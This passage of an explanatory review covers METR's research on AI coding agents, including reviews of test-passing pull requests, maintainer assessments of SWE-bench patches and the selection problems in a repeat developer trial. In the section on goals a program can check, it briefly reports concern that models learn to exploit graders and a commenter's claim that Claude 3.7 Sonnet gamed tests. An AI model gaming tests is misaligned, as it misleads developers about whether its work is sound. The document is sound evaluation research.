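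A failed attempt could be close to working, as one Hypothesis task shows. A user wanted the library to generate examples for type aliases, which are new names for existing types. The agent's fix looked up the original type and used that. This worked for ordinary aliases, but Hypothesis also lets people register their own method of generating examples for a type. The fix ignored any method registered for the alias, so it failed two of the ten tests. The issue doesn't mention registration, though a maintainer had suggested handling aliases like a similar feature that the library already supported. Repairing the fix was estimated to take 20 minutes, less than for the list function that had passed its tests.

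### What was wrong with the code

The reviewers checked each pull request for five kinds of defect. METR reported the results as percentages, but the groups are small enough that counts are easier to read:

| Defect | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Major parts not properly tested | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
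| Documentation missing or below standard | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Errors in formatting, style checks or types | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other quality problems, such as wordy or brittle code | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Two of the tasks needed no documentation, so the third row leaves them out. Every pull request had at least three of the five defects, and three of the 15 had all five.

One of the four attempts that passed the tests did so even though a reviewer judged its core function faulty, the same problem that other researchers found in SWE-bench. The other three did what the issue asked, but reviewers rejected them for lacking other things a finished change needs, so weak tests were not the main reason for the gap here.

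Attempts that passed the tests also had as many defects outside core functionality as attempts that failed, an average of three each. With only four passing attempts, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

### How much weight zero can bear

METR's first chart of the results gave the zero a confidence interval of zero width, as if the agent could never produce a mergeable pull request. METR corrected this the next day. If each attempt has a chance p of being mergeable, the chance that all n reviewed attempts fall short is (1 − p)^n. The upper end of a 95 percent interval is the value of p at which this would happen 2.5 percent of the time:

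p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

For 15 attempts, that gives 22 percent. So the true share of mergeable attempts could be as high as about one in five. (If METR had reviewed all 18 and rejected them all, the limit would be 19 percent.)

To interpret a benchmark score, we need to know what share of the *passing* attempts are mergeable. Only four attempts passed here and none was mergeable, so the upper limit on that share is 60 percent. METR later reviewed a larger set of code that had passed SWE-bench Verified and found roughly half of it good enough to merge. If the share were the same here, all four attempts would be rejected about 6 percent of the time, so the two results are not badly at odds. The fixes in the later study were also much smaller, averaging about 17 lines, which leaves less room for problems.

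The 15 attempts probably provide less evidence than 15 independent observations would. Most came from stdlib, a project with unusually strict rules, and a model without information about those rules will break them repeatedly. METR thought the two projects were fairly representative of those in the trial, but warned that much other software has lower standards, and an agent might do better there.

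The reviewers were METR staff rather than maintainers of the projects. They knew an AI had written the code, and they didn't grade any human pull requests for comparison. They may have been too strict. In the later study, maintainers accepted only 68 percent of human-written fixes that their projects had merged years before. But if these reviewers had been that strict and the code had been flawless, they would have rejected all four passing attempts only about 1 percent of the time. They may instead have been too lenient, since they recorded only the most obvious problems and outsiders can miss breaches of a project's conventions.

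### Would a better prompt have fixed it?

The agent had one attempt at each task, whereas the developers in the trial got comments from a reviewer and revised their code. METR noted that each defect might be easy to fix on its own, for instance by telling the agent that it had forgotten the documentation, as a developer working in Cursor could have done. But most pull requests had several defects, and each correction requires another prompt, another wait and more code to read.

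The prompt was part of the problem. METR told the agent to test its solution, show evidence that it worked and include detailed testing instructions for a reviewer who didn't know the project. METR did not ask for documentation or for permanent tests in the project's own style. If it had, many of the defects in those two rows of the table might have disappeared. METR had spent only a few hours on the instructions, and thought that a prompt written for each project, with good examples, could narrow the gap. It also thought that software built around the model's strengths, or more computation per task, could substantially improve the results.

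The prompt told the agent to run any style checks the project provided, but 11 of the 15 pull requests still had formatting errors. These errors are therefore harder to blame on the prompt.

Later research also suggests that stating a requirement doesn't guarantee that a model will meet it. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 303 repair tasks around requests that reviewers had made on real pull requests. Each task has one test for the bug and a separate test for the reviewer's requirement. In one task, a function that exports data has to raise an error when it can't handle a type of data, and the error message has to name that type. The researchers gave the tasks to agents running on four models and included the requirement in the instructions. Of the 644 repairs that fixed the bug, 221 (34 percent) did not meet the requirement.

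These tasks are partly artificial, because the researchers used AI to plant the bugs. But they suggest that the agent would have left a fair number of METR's pull requests unfinished even with a much better prompt.

### Repair time and the slowdown

METR estimated that the four attempts that passed the tests would need an average of 26 minutes of repair each, about a third of the 1.3 hours the developers had needed for a whole task. The average for all 15 attempts was 42 minutes, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed.

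A developer who starts from the agent's code has 42 minutes of work left instead of 78, which at first seems to make the slowdown more puzzling. Whether this saves time overall depends on how much time using the agent adds, including writing the prompt, waiting and reading the result. The table below shows how much time the agent's code saves on a 78-minute task with a 38 percent pass rate, before subtracting any of that added time.

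| What the developer does with the agent's code | Average minutes saved, before the cost of using the agent |
|---|---|
| Merges passing code as it is; redoes failed tasks by hand | 30 |
| Repairs passing code; redoes failed tasks by hand | 20 |
| Repairs passing code and failed code | 38 |

The first row shows the saving someone might expect if they took the test score at face value. Repairs cut that saving by a third. If using the agent takes 25 minutes per task, the repairs turn a small gain into a small loss. The third row looks best, but the developer doesn't have the hidden tests and can't tell at the start whether the code is nearly right or a dead end.

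None of the rows easily produces a 19 percent slowdown, which would be 15 minutes on this task. Using the agent would have to take up about 35 minutes in the second row and 53 in the third. In the trial's screen recordings, developers spent about 12 minutes of a task this long waiting for the AI and reviewing and cleaning up its output, plus additional time prompting it.

The repair estimates may well be too low. METR's staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the developer's finished solution, so they already knew what the answer looked like. A developer in the trial had to work out what was wrong as well as fix it. METR called the estimates very rough and subjective. The 78 minutes aren't a clean baseline either, because they come from the trial, where the developers presumably did some of these tasks with AI. The developers also often prompted the AI several times for one task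 and discarded much of what it wrote, so they spent time using it more than once.

Unfinished work therefore explains why a 38 percent pass rate was much less useful to a developer than it sounds. It doesn't explain the whole slowdown unless repairs took much longer than METR thought, or developers spent a lot of time on attempts they later threw away.

### Goals that a program can check

METR attributes the gap to reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing automatic checks. Models should therefore improve faster at making code work than at everything else a maintainer wants. Most benchmarks also grade with tests, so they measure the skill that training has improved most, and their scores rise faster than the models' usefulness. METR added that pushing for higher scores could teach models to exploit the grader without making anyone more productive.

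The defects in the 15 pull requests fit this argument, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the agent left out documentation because nobody asked for it. To show that training was the cause, researchers would have to compare models trained in different ways, but METR tested only one model.

The formatting errors don't fit this explanation well. Stdlib's own tools check formatting automatically, so a company could easily reward a model for getting it right. At least part of the gap METR found comes from goals that a program could check but the benchmark's tests don't.

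If so, better graders could close some of the gap. METR thought a lot depended on whether AI models could judge the messier qualities and give useful rewards for them in training. In *METR research update algorithmic vs holistic evaluation*, a forum discussion of the study, one commenter predicted that such methods would make the problem go away within about a year. Another wanted the experiment repeated with a newer model, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted and for gaming tests.

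Several newer benchmarks try to grade what tests miss. One, by He and colleagues, uses additional tests, but the team first had to discard review comments that were only about documentation, formatting, naming or the tests themselves. Those are mostly the things METR's agent got wrong. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) instead uses written criteria, such as whether a change leaves unrelated files alone, and doesn't run the code.

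The most elaborate attempt comes from Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria. The grader checks an agent's new tests by running them on the old, faulty code, where they should fail. It also runs the project's style checks and can limit which files and how many lines the agent may change. An AI model judges qualities such as readability against the maintainer's written criteria. Code that fails any essential criterion scores zero, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains.

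One task is to send every warning a program prints through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent only the first line of a long warning through it and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical today, so the code would pass an ordinary test. But if somebody later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line of those long warnings would go there. A maintainer had made using the function for every warning an essential criterion, and the model failed the task.

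The prediction that the problem would be gone within a year looks too optimistic. In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* gave Claude Opus 5.5 the top score, 45.5 percent, with GPT-6 Astra at 42.8. But its tasks are much harder than METR's, and Cognition doesn't report how often the same code would have passed if judged by tests alone. We therefore can't use the scores to measure how much the gap has narrowed since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

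## Maintainers review code that passed SWE-bench

In METR's 18-task study, METR's own staff judged the code and had no human-written code to compare it with. METR addressed both weaknesses in March 2026 by paying maintainers of SWE-bench projects to review patches that had passed the benchmark's tests (METR, 2026). The Decoder lists Joel Becker and Nate Rush, who also worked on the developer trial, among the study's authors.

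The maintainers would have merged about 39 percent of the passing patches without changes. That figure rises to about 58 percent after adjusting for how often they also rejected human-written fixes.

### How the reviews worked

Four active maintainers took part. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR took five models' existing attempts at those tasks from Epoch AI. The models had passed the tests about as often on these 95 tasks as on the full benchmark, so the sample does not seem unusually easy or hard.

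The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, of which 265 had passed the tests, and 47 of the human fixes that their projects had merged years earlier. METR presented each one as a pull request in a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They accepted each patch or asked for changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated the patch's progress towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100 percent.

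This differed from ordinary review in two ways. The projects' automatic checks could not run on the old code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. This second request favored the AI, because 14 of the 15 pull requests in the earlier study lacked adequate tests.

METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as a rejection. To check whether this was fair, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected valid code. That is fewer than OpenAI's audit of the benchmark might suggest, possibly because the sample included few of the correct solutions that some tests would reject. METR also did not choose the 31 patches at random.

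### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human fixes, although their projects had merged all of them. Reviewers disagree about what is good enough, and a project's standards can change over the years. Some of the rejected AI patches would presumably also have been approved by another reviewer or in another year.

METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 50 percent. METR gives the average gap between the test scores and the maintainers' scores as 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it, which is enough to work out the averages behind them. With p for the share of attempts that pass the tests and m for the share that maintainers accept:

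p − m = 34.9

p − m ÷ 0.68 = 24.2

The solution is m = 22.7 and p = 57.6.

| Average over the five models | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that pass the tests | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Attempts that maintainers would merge | 22.7% | 33.4% |
| Passing attempts that maintainers would merge | 39% | 58% |

So maintainers would reject about 42 percent of the passing code after the adjustment, which METR describes as roughly half. The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 fixes. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 54 to 80 percent, and METR's error bars leave this uncertainty out. Maintainers would reject 27 percent of the passing code if the baseline were at the low end of that range, and 51 percent if it were at the high end.

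Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject good AI code as good human code. If they recognised some of the old human fixes and judged them more leniently, the true baseline is below 0.68, and the acceptance rate for AI patches should be adjusted upward by more.

The progress ratings can be compared directly. Maintainers judged about 85 percent of the human fixes to be at least 80 percent of the way to mergeable, while METR's averages imply that about 59 percent of the passing AI patches got that far. Many of the rejected human fixes therefore needed only a little more work, but about two in five of the passing AI patches needed more than that.

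For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this matters more than the errors other researchers found in SWE-bench's tests. If the 58 percent average held for that model, its benchmark score of 62 percent would mean it fixed about 36 percent of issues well enough to merge.

### Why maintainers said no

Some passing patches did not properly fix the reported issue, and others fixed it but broke something else. Most of the rest had code quality problems, such as wordiness or a style that did not match the project's.

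Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more mergeable patches than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more patches that passed the tests without properly solving the issue. Claude Opus 4 produced hardly any more mergeable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks it passed tests that the older model had failed and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 passed nearly as many tests as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but METR found its code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

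It is unclear whether the gap between test scores and maintainer scores was growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted maintainer scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so chance could explain the difference. When METR kept only the models that led the benchmark when they were released, which left out GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. The trend also varied by project, with the gap widening by more than 20 points a year on Sphinx and pytest but narrowing by 12 on scikit-learn.

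The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, and there are signs of improvement since then. In June 2026, Lu and colleagues scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 34.3 percent on the 100 hardest tasks in FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark of mergeable code. By October, Cognition listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6 percent on a revised version, though the revision may account for some of the increase. *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026) describes a similar change. About 80 percent of the pull requests to de Icaza's project now involve AI. Early AI fixes weren't worth merging, but over the past year most have been "in the right ballpark".

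### Minutes instead of percentages

METR also converted both sets of scores into 50 percent time horizons, using the time estimates that SWE-bench's annotators had made for each task.

| Model | Patches that passed, out of 95 tasks | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
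| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

Time horizons based on the tests are 2 to 20 times as long as those based on the maintainers' reviews. These multiples are very rough because the annotators sorted tasks into only four time bands and METR used a midpoint for each, so a task in the band from 15 minutes to an hour counts as 30 minutes. All the maintainer-based horizons fall in the shortest band, under 15 minutes, so METR had to extend the fitted curves beyond most of the data to estimate them. GPT-5's maintainer-based horizon is two minutes, no longer than that of a model released a year earlier, probably partly because of this extrapolation and partly because of its code quality.

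METR puts the average difference at 27.5, with an interval from 20 to 262. Its chart labels the unit as hours, but the horizons in the table only fit minutes. Its estimate of the difference between the two trends' doubling times is even less precise, with an interval from −158 to +2 months. The only conclusion METR considers robust is that tests greatly overstate the horizon.

The six-minute figure should not replace the 59 minutes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored on METR's own tasks, because the annotators assumed some familiarity with the code when they estimated times, and METR's contractors had none.

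### Four reviewers and one attempt

The adjusted gap was 18 points on scikit-learn, 23 on Sphinx and 43 on pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap could reflect a strict project or a strict reviewer. METR's error bars account for the number of patches but not the number of reviewers, so they are too narrow to apply to other projects. Still, the gap was at least four standard errors on every project, so its existence doesn't depend on one harsh maintainer.

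Seeing the same issue several times could also have made the maintainers harsher or more lenient. METR had them review the patches in rounds, with each issue appearing at most once per round, and found no sign that acceptance changed between rounds.

A bigger limitation for explaining the developer trial is that the agents again had only one attempt, while the human fixes were final versions. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write mergeable code. It is also impossible to tell from a rejection alone whether the corrections would have taken two minutes or an hour. METR concludes only that the gap makes the trial's slowdown "slightly less surprising".

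### Agents' pull requests on public projects

Agents seem to do much better on real projects. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents on GitHub. Projects merged 71.5 percent of them, about twice the adjusted share of attempts that maintainers accepted in METR's study.

One agent accounts for much of that figure. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, count 21,799 pull requests from OpenAI's Codex in the same dataset, of which projects merged 82.6 percent. The merge rate for the other four agents together works out to 51 percent. Codex can also distort comparisons within the data. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) found that projects merged 54 percent of pull requests that credited a co-author, against 80 percent of the rest. But Codex rarely adds such a credit, and the researchers found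 no clear effect from crediting a co-author when they compared similar pull requests by the same agent in the same project.

The rate also depends on which projects are included. Leaving out undecided pull requests raises the overall rate to 77 percent. But *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which included only projects starred by at least 500 users, found a rate of 61 percent.

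A merge also often means something different from a maintainer's approval in METR's study. Yoshioka and colleagues found that submitters had merged their own pull requests in 77.5 percent of the merged cases involving agents, compared with 57.6 percent of those by people. In those agent cases, someone was satisfied with their own agent's work, whereas METR's maintainers were judging a stranger's work.

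Developers can also throw away bad attempts before anyone else sees them, and repair the others. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which nearly half of Claude Code's merged pull requests had needed human revision. And developers choose which tasks to give agents. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merged 84 percent of agents' documentation changes but 64 percent of their bug fixes and 55 percent of their performance improvements. SWE-bench consists mostly of bug fixes, so the overall merge rate is the wrong one to compare with its scores.

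The dataset misses some of the least welcome submissions. It leaves out projects that ban AI pull requests, and *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that some projects now refuse all pull requests from outsiders, partly because AI usually wrote them. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI output. Projects rarely merged them, and only 14 percent of the submitters had disclosed using AI, so a study that finds AI pull requests by their labels would miss many of these.

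Trends in merge rates are hard to interpret because review has changed. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that got no review fell from over 50 percent to about 12 percent by February 2026. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that among agents' pull requests with a recorded review, 58 percent had been reviewed only by other agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports falling merge rates for several kinds of work, which could mean stricter reviewing rather than worse code.

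Comparisons with human code help, but they don't remove selection effects. Davis (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, found that projects merged 54.4 percent of agents' performance improvements and 73.3 percent of people's. Qi and colleagues found that acceptance of an agent's performance fix depended heavily on the agent's record in that project, rising from about a third to 70 percent. The gap in merge rates may therefore partly reflect how much maintainers already trusted the contributor.

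Merged code can also be faulty. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged performance fixes and found that only 18 produced the claimed improvement. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects.

### When a better model disappeared for 19 days

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, compared models used by the same developers. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of them before, during and after the ban, alongside 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

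With Fable 5 available, projects merged 1.4 percentage points more of these developers' pull requests within a week (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied five ordinary upgrades to newer models. With those, the merge rate fell by 0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model can already do. In any case, the merge rate had little room to rise, because projects had merged 93 percent of the Fable 5 users' pull requests before that model came out. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the ban study, authors merged 95 percent themselves, and 90 percent had no approval from anyone else. A model could write much better code, or save its user an hour on every task, without changing these figures much.

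The number of merged pull requests has no such ceiling. After the upgrades, developers who switched models had 2.4 percent more pull requests merged per week than developers who did not, with an interval from −4.9 to +10.2 percent. A useful gain is therefore possible, but the count doesn't show how long each pull request took to write.

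## The repeat trial of late 2025 and its selection problem

In August 2025, a month after publishing its first trial, METR began timing developers again, with more people and newer tools. Six months later, it decided that the method no longer worked because more and more developers were refusing to do some or all of their work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of a speedup, but METR considers the estimates unreliable because of these refusals.

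### A larger trial with newer tools

METR again randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use. Ten of the 16 original participants returned, and METR recruited 47 new ones. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 repositories. The new recruits worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones.

During 2025, many open-source developers began using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work through a task while the developer does something else. METR also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50.

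| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Repeat trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Repeat trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero. Combining the two groups, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a speedup of about 6 percent, with an interval from roughly a 17 percent speedup to a 5 percent slowdown. Whether AI saved time is still unclear from the larger sample.

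There is better evidence that AI's effect on completion time had changed since the first trial. For a job that takes 100 minutes without AI, the time with AI fell from 119 minutes in the first trial to 82 in the second, a drop of 31 percent. If we treat the two trials as independent, the interval for that drop runs from about 5 to 50 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure covers all 16 developers and the second covers only the ten who agreed to return. Better models, more practice with AI and weaker skills at working without it could each explain part of the drop.

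METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". The measured times alone don't establish that. METR also relies on interviews with developers and on the tasks that are missing from the data.

### The tasks developers held back

Some developers turned the trial down because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent told METR they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 by hand.

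In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six of them take 105 minutes each and the other four take 40. The developer knows which four AI speeds up and doesn't want to risk having to do them without it.

| Tasks submitted to the trial | Average minutes with AI | Measured change in time |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 79 | −21% |
| Eight, holding back two of the best four | 89 | −11% |
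| Six, holding back all of the best four | 105 | +5% |

AI saves this developer a fifth of their time, but the trial can still show a slowdown. The coin flip doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the comparison fair among the tasks that developers submit. A larger sample of the same kind wouldn't help either, because it would only give a more precise estimate of AI's effect on those tasks.

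Developers who refuse to take part have the same effect. If a second developer would need only 40 minutes with AI for every 100-minute task, the true average saving for the two developers is about 40 percent. If the second developer refuses to take part, the data don't include that developer's saving.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup, but that the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks are missing. Even a modest share of missing tasks could matter, though. If a tenth of the new recruits' tasks are missing and AI would have halved the time on them, including them would raise the 4 percent speedup to about 10 percent. If 30 percent are missing and AI would have cut the time by 90 percent, as in the developer's account of the 20-hour issues, the speedup would be about 51 percent. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to the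 truth, because the 30 to 50 percent figure is the share of developers who held back any tasks, not the share of tasks they held back.

The missing tasks are those on which developers *expected* AI to help, and the first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. But developers in that trial could roughly tell which tasks suited AI better than others, so the assumed direction of the bias is probably right even if they exaggerated the savings. Some may also have held back tasks more to avoid effort than to save time. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers mostly held back tedious tasks, and AI makes tedious work more pleasant without making it much faster, the bias is smaller than it looks.

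The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made refusals more common. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but it changed the pay and the tools at the same time, so the trial can't separate their effects. At least one participant had held back tasks even at $150 an hour. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, that person warned against still citing the first trial's result three months later.

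Some developers also dropped tasks *after* learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks in that condition. This probably biases the comparison against AI. The first trial largely avoided this problem because its few unfinished tasks were split evenly between the two conditions.

Others said the quality of their work differed between conditions, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. METR doesn't say which condition usually produced better work, so this could bias the result either way. METR judged both problems less serious than the refusals.

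### Timing a developer who runs several agents

Agents also made it harder to say how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends 15 minutes instructing an agent, works on something unrelated for the hour it runs, and then spends 15 minutes checking the result. The same task would have taken 80 minutes by hand.

If the developer reports only the time they spent on the task, the total is 30 minutes, 63 percent less than working by hand. If they report the time from start to finish, it is 90 minutes, 13 percent more than working by hand. Some participants told METR they found it hard to know what to report in this situation.

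Even a perfect record of each task would miss some effects of working on several at once. Switching back and forth may slow down the other task, and if that task belongs to the group without AI, the delay will make working by hand look slower than it is. The trial also compares times one task at a time, so it may miss the benefit of running five agents at once to a developer who cares about how much gets done in a week.

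### Six other designs

METR proposed six ways to continue the research, each of which would leave something unmeasured:

| Design | What it could show | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay | Time saved on tasks that people would otherwise hold back | Changes in how people work over months |
| Observing ordinary work | Which tasks people give to AI, and how they run agents | How long the work would have taken without AI |
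| Questionnaires | People's own view of what AI adds to their work | Whether that view is right |
| Giving everyone the same task | Time saved when nobody can choose the task | Time saved on people's own projects |
| Testing agents alone | Which tasks an agent can finish | Time spent instructing and checking it |
| Randomizing people instead of tasks | The effect of using AI for everything, including several agents at once | People who refuse to go without AI, and small effects |

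Randomizing people would prevent participants from sorting their tasks by whether they want AI for them. But some participants would have to give up AI completely, which would probably drive away even more of the keenest AI users. The trial would also need far more participants, because it could no longer compare each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it.

METR's *Investigación*, the Spanish version of its list of research, includes no further developer trial up to late August 2026. METR has continued to test agents working alone, most recently in the November report by Kinniment and colleagues, and has published results from three of the other approaches.

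### Estimating time saved from transcripts

In a February analysis of agent transcripts, METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff. It calculated a time savings factor for each person:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time spent with AI

METR measured the time with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message to an agent. Each period counted once, however many agents the person was using, which avoids the problem of overlapping tasks. For the time without AI, one language model condensed the transcripts and another estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the background would need to do the successful parts. Failed attempts and time spent setting up agents counted as zero.

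The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 once METR allowed for day-to-day variation. The person with the highest factor, 11.6, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once and sometimes left them unattended for hours. The person with the lowest, 2.1, rarely ran more than one. But the person with the highest factor also used Claude Code for about 11 hours a day, compared with little more than one hour for the person with the lowest, so running agents in parallel may not explain the difference.

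The estimates of time without AI are the weakest part. METR compared 34 of them with estimates by its staff. They were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's estimates, and usually higher, but nobody had done the work by hand in either case. The count of time with AI may also be too low, because half an hour spent reading an agent's code without typing adds little or nothing to it.

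In one session with a factor of 196, a staff member typed two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools. The model estimated that the evaluation would have taken a person 785 minutes, but it's hard to believe anyone would have spent 13 hours on it without AI. When METR looked at eight pull requests by one person, it found that about three and a half were work that person would not have done without AI, and these accounted for nearly half of the estimated time.

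METR treats the factors as a loose upper limit on how much more productive its staff became. The transcripts have the opposite selection problem to the trial, since they contain only tasks for which people chose to use AI. The true figure for developers in general may still lie outside the range between the two results, because the seven METR employees who supplied the transcripts are not much like the trial's 57 open-source developers. Epoch AI later adapted the method to pull requests for OpenAI's Codex and similarly warned that it overstates the gain.

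### Old tasks, new tasks and value

If AI changes what work people do, the time it saves depends on which work we count. In a May note, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, the engineer produces four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

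The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 33 percent. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50 percent. The value of the engineer's work should rise by an amount between these two. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises by 41 percent.

These measures diverge as AI gets better at some tasks than others. When a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the uplift is 67 percent on the old tasks and 200 percent on the new ones, while value rises by 124 percent. The evaluation of 23 tools looks like what METR calls a "Cadillac task", one that people do only because AI has made it quick.

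*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics behind this ordering. The mathematics assumes that people divide their time to get the most value from it, which requires them to know how much AI helps with each task. The developers in METR's first trial did not know this, and METR accepts that the order can reverse in practice.

METR suspects that the tasks in both of its trials lay between the old and the new. Developers may have chosen them partly with AI in mind, but not as freely as they would outside the trial. The −18 and −4 percent figures are therefore hard to translate into a gain in value, even before we consider the tasks developers held back.

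### Asking people what AI is worth

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median reported increase in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. We would expect this pattern if people were doing more Cadillac tasks.

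Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in METR's first trial were taking longer when they used it. The two results involve different people and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the developers in the first trial had also believed AI was helping.

Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. METR looked closely at seven people who reported gains of at least tenfold in two or more answers. It could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

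The median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR gives this little weight because the question was hypothetical and the answers varied greatly. It suggests asking again and actually taking AI away from some respondents. That could show anyone planning another trial how much people need to be paid to work without AI.

### Output at Anthropic and a fixed task

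Another approach is to infer productivity from a company's output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started with Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Using standard economic models, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. The estimate depends on a line of code being worth as much as before, but in the first trial developers using AI wrote 47 percent more lines per forecasted hour and still took longer to finish.

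METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 looked at how fast the company's models were improving. It estimated the pace at about twice the earlier rate, or 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Lorica reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached its conclusions. Models can also improve faster for reasons unrelated to how quickly a developer finishes a task.

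The pilot METR published in November 2026 is closer to a trial. Everyone worked on the same program, a script for further training an AI model, so nobody could withhold the tasks that suited AI. METR counted only active human time, which makes it easier to time people who leave agents running. By this measure, people using Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as people using Claude Opus 4.6.

Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI. This removes a major reason for refusing to take part, but it also means the 1.8 can't be compared with the first trial's slowdown. Making one script run faster is also work that a program can grade, unlike much of what the maintainers in the first trial had to do.

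## Other studies of developers using AI

METR's slowdown was an unusual result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang note in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) that most studies of generative AI in programming and other work find productivity gains of about 15 to 50 percent. The best-known programming experiments among them used older tools than METR's trial and also differed from it in the participants, the code and what the researchers measured.

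### Three experiments before coding agents

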